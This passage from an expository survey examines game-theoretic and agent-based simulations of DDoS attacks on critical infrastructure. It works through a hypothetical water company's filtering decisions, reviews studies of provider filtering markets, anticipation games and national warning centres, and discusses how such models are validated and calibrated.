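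Suppose two providers compete for the water company, which receives one unit of legitimate traffic and one of attack traffic. Both charge 1 per unit delivered, and λ is 2. If neither filters, each bills 2 and wins half the time, for an expected income of 1. If one starts filtering at a charge of 0.6, it bills 1.6, wins 69% of the time and expects 1.10, while the other's expected income falls to 0.62. The rival then does better by filtering too, and they undercut each other until both filter for free and expect 0.5 each, half of what they would earn if neither filtered.

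Zhang and colleagues ran such a model on a map of the internet with more than 60,000 networks. In each round, every provider chose whether to filter and what to charge, based on its rivals' choices in the previous round. Almost all filtered from the first round, and their choices soon settled. The average charge for filtering was about half the price of delivery when attack traffic was half as large as legitimate traffic, and about 80% when it was five times as large. Between 2,500 and 3,000 providers always charged the maximum, and providers with high charges tended to have few competitors.

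The paper may overestimate how many providers would participate. It defines costs for equipment and staff, but its profit formula and printed algorithms omit them, so providers in effect compare incomes. More importantly, each provider filters traffic on its way to its own customers. A provider near the source, with no business relationship to the victim, still has no reason to help.

*Fine-Grained Endpoint-Driven In-Network Traffic Control for Proactive DDoS Attack Mitigation* (2017) surveyed over 100 potential victims of DDoS attacks and found that about 20%, including medical and government institutions, did not use cloud filtering companies, mainly because they could not let a third party see all their traffic. These organisations instead monitored their own links and asked their internet provider to block a flood once it passed a set level. The survey also found that few defences proposed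 by academics had ever been deployed.

Contracts can give a filtering company an incentive as well. *Prediction-Driven Contract Matching with Controlled Overbooking for Cloud-Edge DDoS Scrubbing Markets* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) models businesses that reserve filtering capacity in advance and receive compensation if they don't get it. The filtering company may sell more capacity than it has, as airlines do with seats, because its customers rarely need everything at once. In tests with traffic based on a public data set of attacks, the method kept the risk of a shortfall within its limit in all 100 cases, while a version without the risk check exceeded the limit in all 100. But the contracts covered only a limited share of the suspicious traffic overall.

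This market includes no strategic attacker, but one could exploit overbooking. Suppose a company with 100 Gbps of filtering capacity sells 50 Gbps to each of three operators. It can fully protect any two of them, so an attacker has a strong reason to flood all three at once.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of these games hold legitimate demand fixed, but people reload a page that doesn't appear. In the portal example, only a fifth of the packets get through during a flood of 400 Mbps. If customers resend every lost request until it arrives, their traffic grows from 38 to 245 Mbps. A household that normally sends 0.2 Mbps sends 1.3, which is far above the strict threshold. A company that waits for the flood and then tightens its filter would shut out all its customers, including the ninety households that the strict filter was supposed to protect. Traffic that slows down when packets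 are lost instead leaves more of the link to the attacker.

The games also have only one attacker. If a second attacker with 200 machines joined the first against the loose filter, the company would lose 11 more customers, and the second attacker would pay 20 units to cause that loss. An attacker who knew about the first would stay away or choose another target. But two groups responding to the same political event may well attack without knowing about each other, and together they would overwhelm a company that had bought just enough capacity for one of them.

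Measuring loss in packets is probably the most serious simplification for critical infrastructure. Suppose the water company's portal receives 1,000 requests a minute and the console that controls the pumps receives ten. Blocking half the portal's requests counts as a loss of 500 a minute, while cutting off the console completely counts as a loss of ten. An attacker who maximises lost packets therefore floods the portal, and a defender who minimises them protects it. But losing the portal does at most 1 unit of damage an hour, while losing the console and the pumping station does 14.

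Service doesn't degrade smoothly as packet loss rises. A web page may still load, slowly, when 30% of its packets are lost, while a control connection that needs an answer within a second may break. Fouquet's finding that strong attackers spread their floods depends on damage growing quickly at first and then levelling off. If a service works normally up to a certain loss and then stops, a small flood gains the attacker nothing, and the best attack sends each target just enough traffic to break it. A modeller can represent this by setting a breaking point for each service and using the dependency graph to work out what else fails.

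## Simulated agents that carry the game

When a flood overwhelms a service, other services fail, engineers begin to install a filter, and the attacker looks for the next target. An agent simulation models such sequences, using the dependency graph to determine what fails, timed rules to set how long each action takes, and a model of each side's reasoning to choose the actions.

### One loop, repeated every hour

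The program repeats the same loop until the run ends. For the water company, with a time step of one hour, the loop could look like this:

```
for each hour of the run:
    complete every action whose duration has passed
    cancel every action whose precondition no longer holds
    use the dependency graph to find the unavailable services
    for each agent with no action under way:
        observe what this agent can see
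        update its picture of the network
        predict the opponent's next actions
        choose a rule and start its clock
    add the hourly loss of every unavailable service
```

Each agent observes only what its real counterpart could know. For example, the attacker can test whether the portal responds but can't see a filter that the engineers are still installing. An agent may therefore be wrong about the state of the network, but the program stores the true state separately and uses it to calculate the losses.

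The simulation uses game theory in the step where each agent predicts its opponent's actions. Without this step, each agent chooses a rule from the current state alone, and the program is an ordinary agent simulation. The prediction can come from equilibrium probabilities, level-k reasoning or a search through an anticipation game.

The order of the steps affects the results. If the program updated the dependencies only after the agents had chosen, the attacker might waste two hours flooding a console that had already failed. Both agents also have to choose their actions based on the same state. If the defender saw the result of the attacker's move before choosing, it would have information that no real defender would have.

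One-hour steps are convenient for an example but too long for most real floods, which end in under ten minutes. The program would either miss these floods or count each as a full hour. A modeller can use shorter steps or have the program skip to the time when the next action finishes.

Prediction usually takes most of the computing time, especially if the agents predict each other's predictions. If an agent compares 4,096 sequences of moves at each decision and assumes that its opponent does the same, it has to simulate the opponent's 4,096 comparisons at least once for each of its own sequences. A single decision then takes about 17 million comparisons.

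### Nine hours at the water company

The earlier rules still apply. A flood takes two hours to build up, and a filter takes three hours to install. Once installed, the filter restores the service and protects it permanently. Each side can have only one action under way at a time, but the botnet is large enough to keep earlier floods going while it builds up the next. The attacker floods the targets in descending order of damage, starting with the name server D (15 units an hour), then the console K (14) and the portal P (1).

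A defender who predicts this order begins to filter D at hour 0, before anything has failed:

| Hour | Attacker | Defender | Services down | Loss until the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts to flood D | Predicts D and starts to filter it | None | 0 |
| 2 | Exhausts D and starts on K | Is still installing the filter | D, P, K, W | 15 |
| 3 | Is still building up the flood of K | Completes the filter, predicts K and starts on it | None | 0 |
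| 4 | Exhausts K and starts on P | Is still installing the filter | K, W | 28 |
| 6 | Exhausts P | Completes the filter and starts on P | P | 3 |
| 9 | | Completes the last filter | None | |

At hour 2, the loop completes the flood of D, and the dependency graph adds P, K and the pumping station W to the list of failures. The attacker is free again and chooses K. The defender is busy, so the program skips the defender's decision and adds 15 units for the hour. At hour 3, the filter restores D and everything that depends on it. The defender has to predict again and picks K, although K is working normally.

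The total loss is 46. A defender who waits for a service to fail before filtering it loses 92, twice as much, because the filters at D, K and P are ready only at hours 5, 8 and 11. The two runs use the same network, attacker and rules, so the whole difference comes from the prediction.

An attacker can also predict what the defender will do. If the attacker expects the filter at D to be ready by hour 3, flooding D would cause only one hour of outage, while flooding K first would cause four, because the defender won't have filtered K until hour 6. The attacker therefore floods K and then P, skips D, and causes a loss of 61. A modeller who tested the defender only against the simpler attacker would have estimated the loss at 46.

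### The Austrian models

Researchers at the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria combined agent simulation with anticipation games to model DDoS attacks. They began with infrastructure in general. *A Generic Approach to Critical Infrastructure Modeling and Simulation* (Rybnicek, Poisel and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to model the organisations that supply services such as water and power, and outlined a prototype. The work aimed to help reduce the effects of breakdowns, whatever their cause.

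A year later, Poisel and colleagues turned to DDoS attacks. They chose agent simulation because it can represent how different actors behave over time, and added game-theoretic elements, "such as Anticipation Games", to represent the agents' decisions and interactions. The paper introduces a concept, illustrates it with a short example from practice and gives the architecture of a research prototype. Its index terms also include attack/defence graphs and an ontology, a formal vocabulary for the things in a model and their relations. This would let several operators describe their systems in the same terms.

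The words "such as" allow two different designs. In the simpler one, the agents use only the timed rules and dependency graph of an anticipation game and choose among the rules in some other way. In the more ambitious one, each agent searches the game for its best play before it acts. Bursztein's program took 17 minutes to search a game with four sites and three types of exploit. At that speed, 1,000 runs with ten searches each would take about 118 days.

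Another difficulty with the second design is that the search picks the moves of both sides, and the opponent may move differently. If the defender's agent finds a play in which the attacker floods D and then K, but the simulated attacker starts with K, the rest of the play is useless and the agent has to search again from the new state. A modeller could avoid this by solving the game in advance for every state the agents might reach, but this is feasible only for a small network.

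In 2014, the group extended the approach from DDoS attacks to cyberattacks on infrastructure in general, again with a motivating example and an overview of the prototype. The group's later publications cite Bursztein's NetQi, the multi-agent simulation library MASON, and OpenL Tablets, a tool for writing rules as tables. The prototype may therefore have kept its attack and response rules in tables that a security expert could edit without programming.

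Simon Tjoa and Marlies Rybnicek returned to anticipation games in a chapter of *Cyber Attack Information System* (Leopold, Bleier and Skopik, 2015), which includes a DDoS scenario and a section on the prototype. They observe that nobody had a uniform map of the dependencies between infrastructures, so people could only guess at the consequences of a large outage. Their approach lets operators model their infrastructures separately, then simulates threats against the combined model. The results can guide protection in advance or give warning of further failures during an attack.

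The abstracts of these four works show that the combination can be designed and partly programmed, but they report no quantitative results. They give no evidence about how closely its forecasts match real outages, or whether agents that anticipate an attack defend better than those that react to one.

### What a national centre would simulate

The book by Leopold and colleagues came out of a 2011–2013 project funded by Austria's security research programme. Its partners included the Federal Chancellery and the ministries of defence and the interior. They wanted to know how a national cyber centre could detect attacks, estimate their effects and warn the organisations at risk.

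Skopik, Fiedler and Lendl (2013), in *Cyber Attack Information Sharing*, work through an invented case. A company that builds and runs industrial control systems joins the centre and receives the number 471. It reports the outside services it needs, with the supplier's number and a four-digit postcode for the place of use:

| Service | Supplier | Supplier's number |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Energieverband | 5 |
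| Network line | TelekabelAG | 46 |
| Internet service | Business-ISP | undefined |
| Telephone | TelekabelAG | 46 |

The company keeps its internal dependencies confidential, which makes it easier to persuade operators to take part but limits what the centre can calculate. For example, the water company would report that it needs an outside name server, but not that its pumps depend on the console and the console on that server. The centre would see only the dependency on the name server and would have to ask how much damage losing the server would cause.

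In this list, the company's network line and telephone both come from TelekabelAG, and its internet service presumably runs over that line. A flood that overwhelmed TelekabelAG could cut off all three, including the email the company is supposed to use to send its reports to the centre. The list also lacks a number for the internet provider. Until that provider is in the model, the centre can't trace how a flood reaches the company through it.

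The centre runs its model when an organisation with a significant market share reports a service. It simulates several kinds of attack on that service and classifies the supplier by how badly others would suffer. The centre also runs the model when somebody reports a serious incident, simulating the loss of the affected service to find out which organisations it would disrupt, how badly, and whether the failures would spread further. It then decides whom to warn. Skopik and colleagues advise against warning everyone, because this makes leaks more likely and recipients start to overlook the messages that concern them.

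The second use may come too late for a DDoS attack. The invented case is an intrusion. A detector raises an alarm at 00:21, the anomaly disappears at 00:46, and the technician on call finds nothing. A colleague takes over at 07:50 and informs the head of security at 11:06. Outside specialists start work at 15:30, and the company reports to the centre only after they finish their first analysis, early the next morning. A flood is much easier to recognise, so the report would arrive sooner, but most floods end in less than half an hour, so simulating in advance is probably more useful for DDoS attacks.

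The pilot study contains no game. Its simulation models what happens if a service fails, and the attacker doesn't respond when the centre warns the next victim. Skopik and colleagues know that attackers respond, because the centre in their scenario warns that the intruders may notice the countermeasures and damage the systems they still control. Modelling that reaction would require an attacker agent that makes its own observations and choices.

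### Random moves at Oak Ridge

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States built a simulation with two such agents, but had them choose actions by chance. Their patent application, *Information Security Analysis Using Game Theory And Simulation* (Abercrombie and Schlicher, 2014), defines each action by a starting state, a resulting state, two probabilities and a payoff. P(a) is the probability that the agent attempts the action when it has the opportunity, and P(s) is the probability that an attempt succeeds. The payoff is a score that can also represent a delay.

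In each simulated minute, both agents can act. If their actions would lead to different states, the program can pick one at random, with a 50% chance for each. In the patent's example, the program runs the simulation 1,000 times, for up to 250 simulated minutes each, and averages the results. The output includes the probability that an attack succeeds and the probabilities that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

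The first scenario concerns a web server. The patent supplies the probabilities, and the average times follow from them:

| Action | P(a) | P(s) | Chance per minute | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker begins an attack | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| Attacker compromises the server | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| Defender detects the compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| Defender removes it and restarts the server | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20 minutes |

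The server is intact for about 6 minutes at a time and then compromised for about 24, so over a long run it is compromised about 80% of the time. The exact figure depends slightly on how the program counts the minutes between steps. This estimate ignores anything else the attacker might do after breaking in.

This figure depends much more on the assumption about the attacker than on the defender's alertness. If the defender noticed every compromise within a minute, the share would fall only from 80% to 78%. If the attacker's P(a) were 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would fall to 44%. Abercrombie and Schlicher suggest taking the probabilities from research and surveys, but how often an attacker tries is one of the hardest quantities to observe, and it may change as soon as the defence changes.

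Neither agent in this example predicts the other. The attacker keeps trying at the same rate whether repairs take two minutes or twenty. A modeller may limit the defender to countering the attacker's latest action, on the reasoning that a competent administrator recognises a problem in their own system. In the water company's run, such a defender would lose 92 units instead of 46.

The chosen probabilities aren't an equilibrium either, unless each attempt lowers the attacker's payoff. An attacker who wanted to keep the server compromised would act at every opportunity, which would raise the share from 80% to 89%. The printed payoffs don't explain the attacker's restraint or the defender's behaviour. Detection scores −1 and repair scores −20, so a defender maximising the score would leave the server compromised. The model would need a penalty for each minute of compromise before the scores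 could guide either player's choices.

In another scenario, the attacker, who has already compromised the web server, installs a backdoor and a program that records network traffic, then runs a denial-of-service virus on the server. Traffic rises and performance drops until the defender identifies and removes the virus. Because the flood starts inside the network, a filter at the internet provider would not stop it.

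*Information Security Analysis Using Game Theory and Simulation*, the laboratory's summary of the invention, contrasts its method with stochastic games, in which each state leads to the next with some probability that depends on the players' moves. It objects that such models assume the defender always detects attacks, the probabilities are fixed before the game starts, and the players always move at the same time. It adds that most of them can't handle large systems. The web server example drops the first assumption but keeps fixed probabilities, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to solve it. Simulation is worth the extra work when several scenarios run in one network and affect each other, for instance when the administrator restarting the web server has no time to look at the file server.

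### From failure scenarios to dollars

The same group applied the method to the network of smart meters that connects customers to their electricity company. A working group of the US electricity sector had documented 29 ways such a network could fail. *Security Analysis of Selected AMI Failure Scenarios Using Agent Based Game Theoretic Simulation* (Abercrombie, Schlicher and Sheldon, 2014) analysed five of them and turned them into rules for a game. It sorted the five into threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A DDoS attack would mainly threaten availability.

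Abercrombie and Sheldon extended the work beyond meters in *Security Analysis of Smart Grid Cyber Physical Infrastructures Using Game Theoretic Simulation* (2015). They extracted four generic scenarios from the working group's study of the electricity sector and used the same three types of threat.

Documented scenarios have an advantage over rules that a modeller invents, because engineers who know the equipment have already agreed that the sequence of events is plausible. But they limit the attacker to ideas that somebody has written down. If the working group had overlooked the water company's name server, no simulated attacker could flood it. Scenarios also don't give the probability of each step in a failure, so the modeller has to find those numbers elsewhere.

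*Cryptographic Key Management and Critical Risk Assessment* (Abercrombie, 2014) connects the simulation to mean failure cost, the average loss in dollars per day to each person or organisation with a stake in the system. The calculation combines how much each of them would lose if the system failed to meet a security requirement, how likely a failed component is to cause such a failure, and how likely each threat is to make a component fail. The simulation is meant to improve the estimates of how likely the threats are.

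With a single threat, component and requirement, the calculation is a multiplication. Suppose the water company would lose $100,000 if its pumps became unavailable, a failed console has a 50% chance of causing that, a traffic flood has a 40% chance of disabling the console, and the chance of a flood on any day is 1%. The expected loss is 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = $200 a day, so filtering at $150 a day looks worthwhile. If the simulation has overestimated the chance of a flood by a factor of two, the expected loss is $100 a day and the filtering costs more than it saves.

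This approach treats the chance of a DDoS flood as fixed, like the chance of a storm. But a filter may lead the attacker to choose a different target, so the company would have to recalculate the chances of the other threats each time it bought protection.

### Consumers and teams

So far, the agents have been a single attacker and a single defender. Busby and colleagues combine a game with a society of consumer agents to model critical utilities. Consumers belong in such a model because their behaviour can change the damage even when neither player acts.

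Suppose a DDoS attack disables the water company's console, and the supply continues from a tank that holds 1,500 cubic metres. The town's 50,000 households normally use 750 cubic metres an hour, so the tank lasts two hours. If news of the attack leads one household in ten to fill a 100-litre container every hour, demand rises by 500 cubic metres an hour and the tank is empty after 72 minutes. An attacker who foresees this can cause a shortage with a shorter attack, and a defender may do better to delay the announcement or word it differently.

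These consumers can follow a rule such as "store water if three neighbours have done so" without reasoning about the attacker, and the rule can produce a rush that no single household intended. A two-player payoff table could include the resulting shortage, but the modeller would first have to work out its size, and simulation is a practical way to do that.

Igor Kotenko and Alexander Ulanov simulate teams of DDoS attackers and cooperating defenders. In *Agent-based modelling and simulation of network cyber-attacks and cooperative defence mechanisms*, Kotenko calls the contest between attackers and defence systems an urgent research problem. He stresses that experienced attackers use sophisticated strategies, which can include gathering information about the target before attacking.

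Cooperation can help defenders even when none of them predicts anything. Suppose three internet providers each raise an alarm when 150 machines in their network send suspicious traffic to the same address. An attacker can use 149 machines in each network, or 447 in total, without triggering an alarm. If the providers add up their counts and apply the same threshold to the total, the attacker can use only 149 machines altogether.

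The exchange takes time, however. If the providers compare their counts every five minutes, a flood that starts just after one comparison runs for almost five minutes before anyone notices. A simulation with separate agents can include this delay, whereas a game with one defender in effect assumes that all three providers share information instantly. The simulation can also include a provider that joins late or ignores the alarm because the victim isn't its customer.

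### From simulated runs to an equilibrium

A modeller can simulate every pairing of attacker and defender plans, record the losses, and solve the resulting table as a game. *Simulation and Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Attacker-Defender Game* (2012) uses agent-based simulation to derive Nash equilibrium strategies for a simple network security game. The attacker tries to cause as much damage as possible, while the defender tries to limit the loss within a budget. According to the paper, the method can be applied to many other security games.

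For the water company, take the attacker who floods D, K and P in that order, and the one who skips D. The defender can filter D first or K first. Four runs of the loop give these losses:

| | Filter D, then K, then P | Filter K, then D, then P |
|---|---|---|
| Flood D, then K, then P | 46 | 63 |
| Flood K, then P | 61 | 19 |

If a service's filter is ready before the attacker floods that service, the attacker immediately moves on to the next target. The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the defender filters D first with probability 44/59 (about 75%) and loses 50.3 on average.

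That average holds only against the two attack plans in the table. A third plan, to flood K, then D, then P, causes a loss of 60 if the defender filters D first and 47 if the defender filters K first. Against a defender who filters D first 75% of the time, it causes an average loss of 56.7, so that mixture is not the best defence when the attacker can use the third plan. With this plan added to the table, the defender should filter D first only 53% of the time. The average loss rises to 53.9, and the attacker no longer has reason to use the plan that skips D.

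Nothing in the first four runs pointed to the missing plan. A modeller has to think of it or have a program search for it, as in Lanier and Vorobeychik's training method, which keeps adding new responses to the table. They built their simulator in OpenAI Gym, a standard framework for training programs that learn from rewards, so a modeller can use the same simulated network to train the players and fill in the table. The search may still stop before it finds an important plan.

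Solving the original game directly would avoid this problem if the game is small enough. The model checker for anticipation games covers every play that the rules allow, while a simulation covers only the plays that occur in its runs. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker picks the right one of ten actions three times in a row. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 1,000 runs on average, and 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of containing no success. The modeller might then report that the attack never works, or that it succeeds 0.1% of the time. A real attacker who has studied the network and knows the three actions would succeed every time.

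## Checking the models against theory and evidence

A simulation of the water company can be wrong in four ways. The program may contain a mistake, it may misrepresent the game, its inputs may differ from real costs and times, or real attackers may behave differently from the simulated ones. A model that passes one check can still fail the others, and each check calls for different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
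|---|---|
| Does the program implement the model? | Step-by-step traces of single runs, and test cases with known results |
| Does it reproduce a game with a known solution? | Simulated averages and choices that match the calculated equilibrium |
| Do the inputs match measured values? | Outage costs, installation times and attack records from operators |
| Do the predictions match real attacks? | Attacks or exercises that the modeller did not use to set the inputs |

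The first two checks are forms of verification. Calibration means setting the inputs to match measurements, and validation means comparing the output with something outside the model. *Towards Standardizing Validation Practices in Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses the same three terms and proposes a common procedure, which agent-based modelling has lacked.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) uses Sargent's standard of operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its purpose across the cases it is supposed to cover. A model that only has to show which service to filter first can still be useful if its loss estimate is off by half, but that error would be too large for a model used to set an insurance premium.

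### A solved game as a test case

Some tests of the water company's program need no data. The loss should be 0 when the attacker is switched off, and the nine-hour run should give exactly 46.

The game with one filter allows a stronger test because we can calculate the answer with algebra. If both sides use their equilibrium probabilities, the company loses 7.24 an hour on average. Single runs give losses of 0, 14 or 15, with a standard deviation of about 7.2. The average of 1,000 runs should therefore fall between 6.8 and 7.7 about 19 times in 20, and an average of 9 almost certainly means there is a bug.

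An attacker agent can produce the correct average loss without adapting to the defender, because flooding D every time causes the same average loss against the company's equilibrium mixture. The modeller therefore also has to check how often the agent chooses each target, and whether it switches to K when the filter stays at D.

### Equilibrium theory beside a large simulation

*A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks* (Pal, Bluestein and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference 2025) compares a theoretical equilibrium for infrastructure networks with a Monte Carlo simulation, which averages over many random runs.

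The theory uses an auction-style contest success function, in which the side that spends more on a node always wins it and the defender wins ties. The attacker can break some groups of nodes by winning any one node, but must win every node in groups that contain spares. The attacker gains v_A if at least one group breaks, the defender gains v_D if every group stays intact, and each side's spending is subtracted from its payoff.

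Let S be the number of nodes in the groups without spares, plus 1/n for each group of n interchangeable nodes. If v_D is at least v_A × S, the attacker's expected payoff at equilibrium is 0 and the defender's is v_D − v_A × S. Suppose the water company's service needs both D and K, with v_D = 30 and v_A = 10. Then S is 2 and the company's expected payoff is 10. If it replaces D with two interchangeable name servers, S falls to 1.5 and its expected payoff rises to 15.

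Pal and colleagues conclude that the attacker should concentrate on a single node, chosen at random, while the defender has to spread protection over the whole network. This can't be right for a group of spares, since by their own rule an attack on one spare achieves nothing.

The simulation used random meshes, stars and trees with 500 nodes each, and ran each configuration 1,000 times. The attacker had a budget of 75 units and the defender 35. Both chose nodes at random or by a measure of centrality, such as the number of connections. The attacker first tried the most central 5% of nodes at 1 unit each, then the neighbours of captured nodes at half a unit each. In the unweighted networks, the attacker's budget was enough for 25 direct attacks and 100 attacks on neighbours, so the attacker could capture at most a quarter of the network.

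Protecting central nodes worked at least 20% better than random protection and up to 80% better than no protection. Each side's choice of centrality measure made little difference, but the shape of the network mattered a great deal, with trees resisting attacks about 50% better than stars and meshes. The choice of measure could be expected to matter little in a star, at least, because every measure ranks the hub first and the other nodes equal.

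For direct attacks, the simulation follows a noisy version of the theory's rule. An attack succeeds 90% of the time against an undefended node and 10% of the time against a node with one unit of defence, compared with 100% and 0% in the theory. The models differ more in how attacks spread and how losses are counted. In the simulation, attacks can spread to neighbouring nodes, and losses depend on how many nodes are captured. In the theory, attacks don't spread, and players lose everything if one group is broken. The two models therefore lead to opposite advice on trees. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so in the theory every node on the route is a weak link. In the simulation, trees do well, probably because a captured node has few neighbours to infect. An operator worried about floods should give more weight to the theory on this point, since customers care whether a route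 still works.

The simulation therefore doesn't test the equilibrium. A direct test would keep the theory's rules, let both sides draw their spending from the equilibrium distributions, and check that the payoffs match the predictions and that neither side can do better by switching plans.

### What surveys of the field found

In *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling for Cybersecurity*, Vestad and Yang (2024) found that 27 of 36 papers on agent models of security gave little or no account of validation. (They count 39 papers elsewhere in the survey and don't explain the difference.) Several of the remaining papers relied only on experts' judgement that the model looked right. Three papers didn't describe their software, which makes the work hard to repeat. Vestad and Yang recommend verifying the program, comparing it with data, expert judgement or other models, and then varying the inputs to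 see how much the results change.

A newer and larger survey, *Simulation in Cybersecurity* (Serena, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 135 papers from 25 years and concluded that simulation suits denial-of-service attacks better than most other threats, because traffic, resource use and availability are easy to measure. It also found that researchers who write their own simulators rarely publish the code. One of the reviewed studies compared simulated denial-of-service attacks on a wireless network with a real testbed and found that the simulation was highly accurate under heavy load. This result supports the traffic model but doesn't test assumptions about how an attacker picks targets.

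Even a careful validation can fail to test how attackers and defenders interact. Dobson and Carley (2024), in *Cyber Team Performance Simulation and Validation using Cyber-FIT Version 4.0*, checked a military simulation of attackers and defenders part by part. They based some inputs on a survey of about 20 security professionals and showed the model to three experts. They then compared the simulation's network traffic with real traffic, but with the simulated attackers and defenders switched off. The density of connections was 0.0006 in the simulation and 0.0002 to 0.0004 in the real data, which they count as a match in scale. But density depends on the size of the network, and the simulation had 2,500 computers while the real network had about 25,000. If the traffic sample covered all of them, a real computer had roughly five times as many connections as a simulated one.

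Dobson and Carley's finding about defender skill reflects an expectation they built into their model. Their first formula made an expert 2.25 times as likely as an average defender with the same experience to restore a system in each time step. They considered the effect on performance too small to be realistic and added multipliers from the Fibonacci sequence, which raised the ratio to 9.75. In the simulation, when a team's average skill rose slightly, from 2 to 2.25, systems stayed compromised for 85% less time against a strong attacker. Experts' agreement that skill matters this much is weak support for the formula, because Dobson and Carley had already adjusted it to make skill matter more.

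### Where payoffs, durations and costs come from

An outage's cost is usually estimated as hourly turnover multiplied by the outage's length. NBIP and SIDN's *DDoS report 2018* (2018) applied this method to Dutch companies attacked in 2017. NBIP runs a shared filtering service, and SIDN manages the .nl internet domain. SIDN's marketing manager, Michiel Henneke, concedes in *DDoS protection prevents major losses for Dutch business community* that the numbers aren't precise, because nobody knows how many sales an outage destroys and how many it delays. If a shop sells $1,000 of goods an hour and four in five customers come back later, a three-hour outage costs it $600 in sales, rather than the $3,000 this method gives. Many of the estimated losses also never occurred, because filtering had stopped the attacks.

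Turnover is a poor measure of the water company's losses. A customer who can't pay a bill at noon will pay it at three, so the portal's outage costs almost no revenue. An hour without the pumping station has no market price. The company could add up overtime, water deliveries by lorry and contractual penalties, but it would still have to put a value on customers going without water. *Business and social evaluation of denial of service attacks* (Pau, 2009) bases an estimate on time preference, the extra value people place on having something now instead of later, so it at least addresses delay directly.

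Modellers can use drills and incident logs to estimate how long a defender's actions take, but these times vary with preparation. In a study of a financial organisation, Zeijlemaker and Rouwette found that the response to a DDoS attack takes longer if staff don't know the system under attack, have no written procedure agreed with the internet provider, or can't log in over a separate connection. Interviewees expected the delay to grow faster than the number of such gaps. The water company's three hours for installing a filter might therefore be one hour after a good drill and eight if several of these gaps occur together.

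Averages are especially misleading for attack duration. Zeijlemaker and Rouwette accept an average of about ten minutes but cite one attack that lasted 80 days. If 999 attacks last ten minutes and one lasts 80 days, the mean is just over two hours, though no attack lasted close to that long. A modeller should therefore draw durations from the whole distribution.

The attacker's costs are the hardest to observe. According to *Business Model of a Botnet* (2018), renting a large botnet for DDoS attacks can cost several thousand dollars a day. An attacker who owns the botnet pays no rent but gives up the income from renting it out, so the rental price is a reasonable first estimate of an attack's cost to an owner who wants money. It is a poor estimate for a hacktivist, who might never have rented out the botnet.

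### What incident records leave out

Records of past attacks can mislead a modeller who uses them to calibrate an attacker, because the defence affects which attacks are recorded. Suppose the water company guards D nine days in ten and K on the tenth, and attackers flood the two equally often. Out of 100 floods, 5 take down D and 45 take down K. An analyst who sees only the outages will conclude that attackers prefer K by nine to one. If the company then moves the filter to K permanently, 50 floods take down D, and the total loss from 100 one-hour floods rises from 705 to 750. The records also omit attacks that a visible defence deters.

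Where attacks are observed introduces another bias, as the gap between ENISA's and Cloudflare's counts suggests. In *The Age of DDoScovery*, Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) studied this bias systematically by comparing 24 industry reports and then ten data sets from companies and universities covering 2019 to 2023. They traced the discrepancies to differences in data sources, observation points, methods and settings. They also used academic data to examine an industry claim that reflection attacks with forged addresses had become relatively less common in 2021–2022, and stressed that such independent checks are hard.

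Amplification attacks, which use other people's servers to magnify traffic, may have different victims from botnet attacks. Vetrivel, Noroozian and colleagues (2023) made the first empirical comparison of the two groups of victims. A modeller who estimates target preferences from only one type of attack shouldn't assume that they hold for the other.

Vestad and Yang hope that mandatory incident reporting will produce better data, and they mention health-privacy and data-protection laws. But those laws mainly cover personal data, so they probably don't apply to many flooding attacks.

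### Three years of records from one organisation

Zeijlemaker and Rouwette's study, *A financial evaluation of DDOS defences dynamics from an organisational perspective*, shows how much researchers can model using real records. It uses system dynamics, which describes quantities and feedback loops with equations instead of simulating individual agents. In one loop, a successful attack encourages further attacks because hackers hear about it. In another, a long quiet period leads managers to cut the defence budget.

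Zeijlemaker and Rouwette based the model's structure on about 30 interviews and the organisation's own policies. They tested extreme conditions in some 20,000 scenarios and compared the output with 36 months of records. The organisation had seen 36 attacks, about one a month, and the simulations produced between 25 and 48. The comparison is calibration as much as validation, because they had also used observed attacks to check the model's starting probability.

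An inconsistency in the appendices shows why verification still matters. They give the longest simulated attack as 0.09 months, which they equate with about 4.5 hours. Even counting only the hours from 7.30 to midnight, when customers are active, 0.09 months is about 45 hours. Either the printed figure should be 0.009, or the longest attacks in the model last ten times as long as intended. The software's unit check wouldn't catch such an error, because both values are times.

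The more serious limitation is that none of the attacks in those 36 months succeeded. If the true chance of a successful attack were 8% a month, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The records are therefore compatible with anything from zero to about 16 successful attacks over the next 17 years. They also can't test the loop in which successful attacks attract more attackers, because the loop never started. No data set could check the part of the model that deals with customers' trust, which is based on interviews and research on other kinds of incident.

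Zeijlemaker and Rouwette ran the model for 240 months, 204 of them in the future. The financial value of the defences held roughly steady from month 60 to month 120 and then fell sharply, partly because providers' shared filtering capacity was more often in use by other customers. Investing faster made the decline worse. Moving customers and systems onto one platform gave a higher and more stable value, since the organisation could concentrate its protection there. The shared-capacity mechanism is plausible and worth operators' attention, but the date of the downturn deserves little confidence. The advice to use one platform is riskier still, because a flood that got through would take down everything on it, and the records contain no successful attack from which to estimate that loss.

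### Which inputs change the decision

A modeller who can't measure an input can find out whether it matters. The least certain number in the water company's game is the cost of an hour without the pumping station W, which has been 10 so far. If it is 2, a flood of D costs 7 and a flood of K costs 6. The defender then guards D with probability 7/13 and loses 42/13 on average. Other values give:

| Hour without W | Flood of D | Flood of K | Chance of guarding D | Average loss |
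|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 56% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 54% | 3.2 |
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 52% | 7.2 |
| 100 | 105 | 104 | 50% | 52.2 |

Changing W's cost barely affects where the company should put the filter, because that cost adds equally to both floods, but it greatly changes the expected loss and therefore what is worth spending on defense. A second filter would let the company guard D and K all the time, leaving at most the portal's loss of 1. That would save 6.2 an hour if W costs 10 and 2.2 if it costs 2. At a price of 4, the company should buy the filter in the first case but not in the second.

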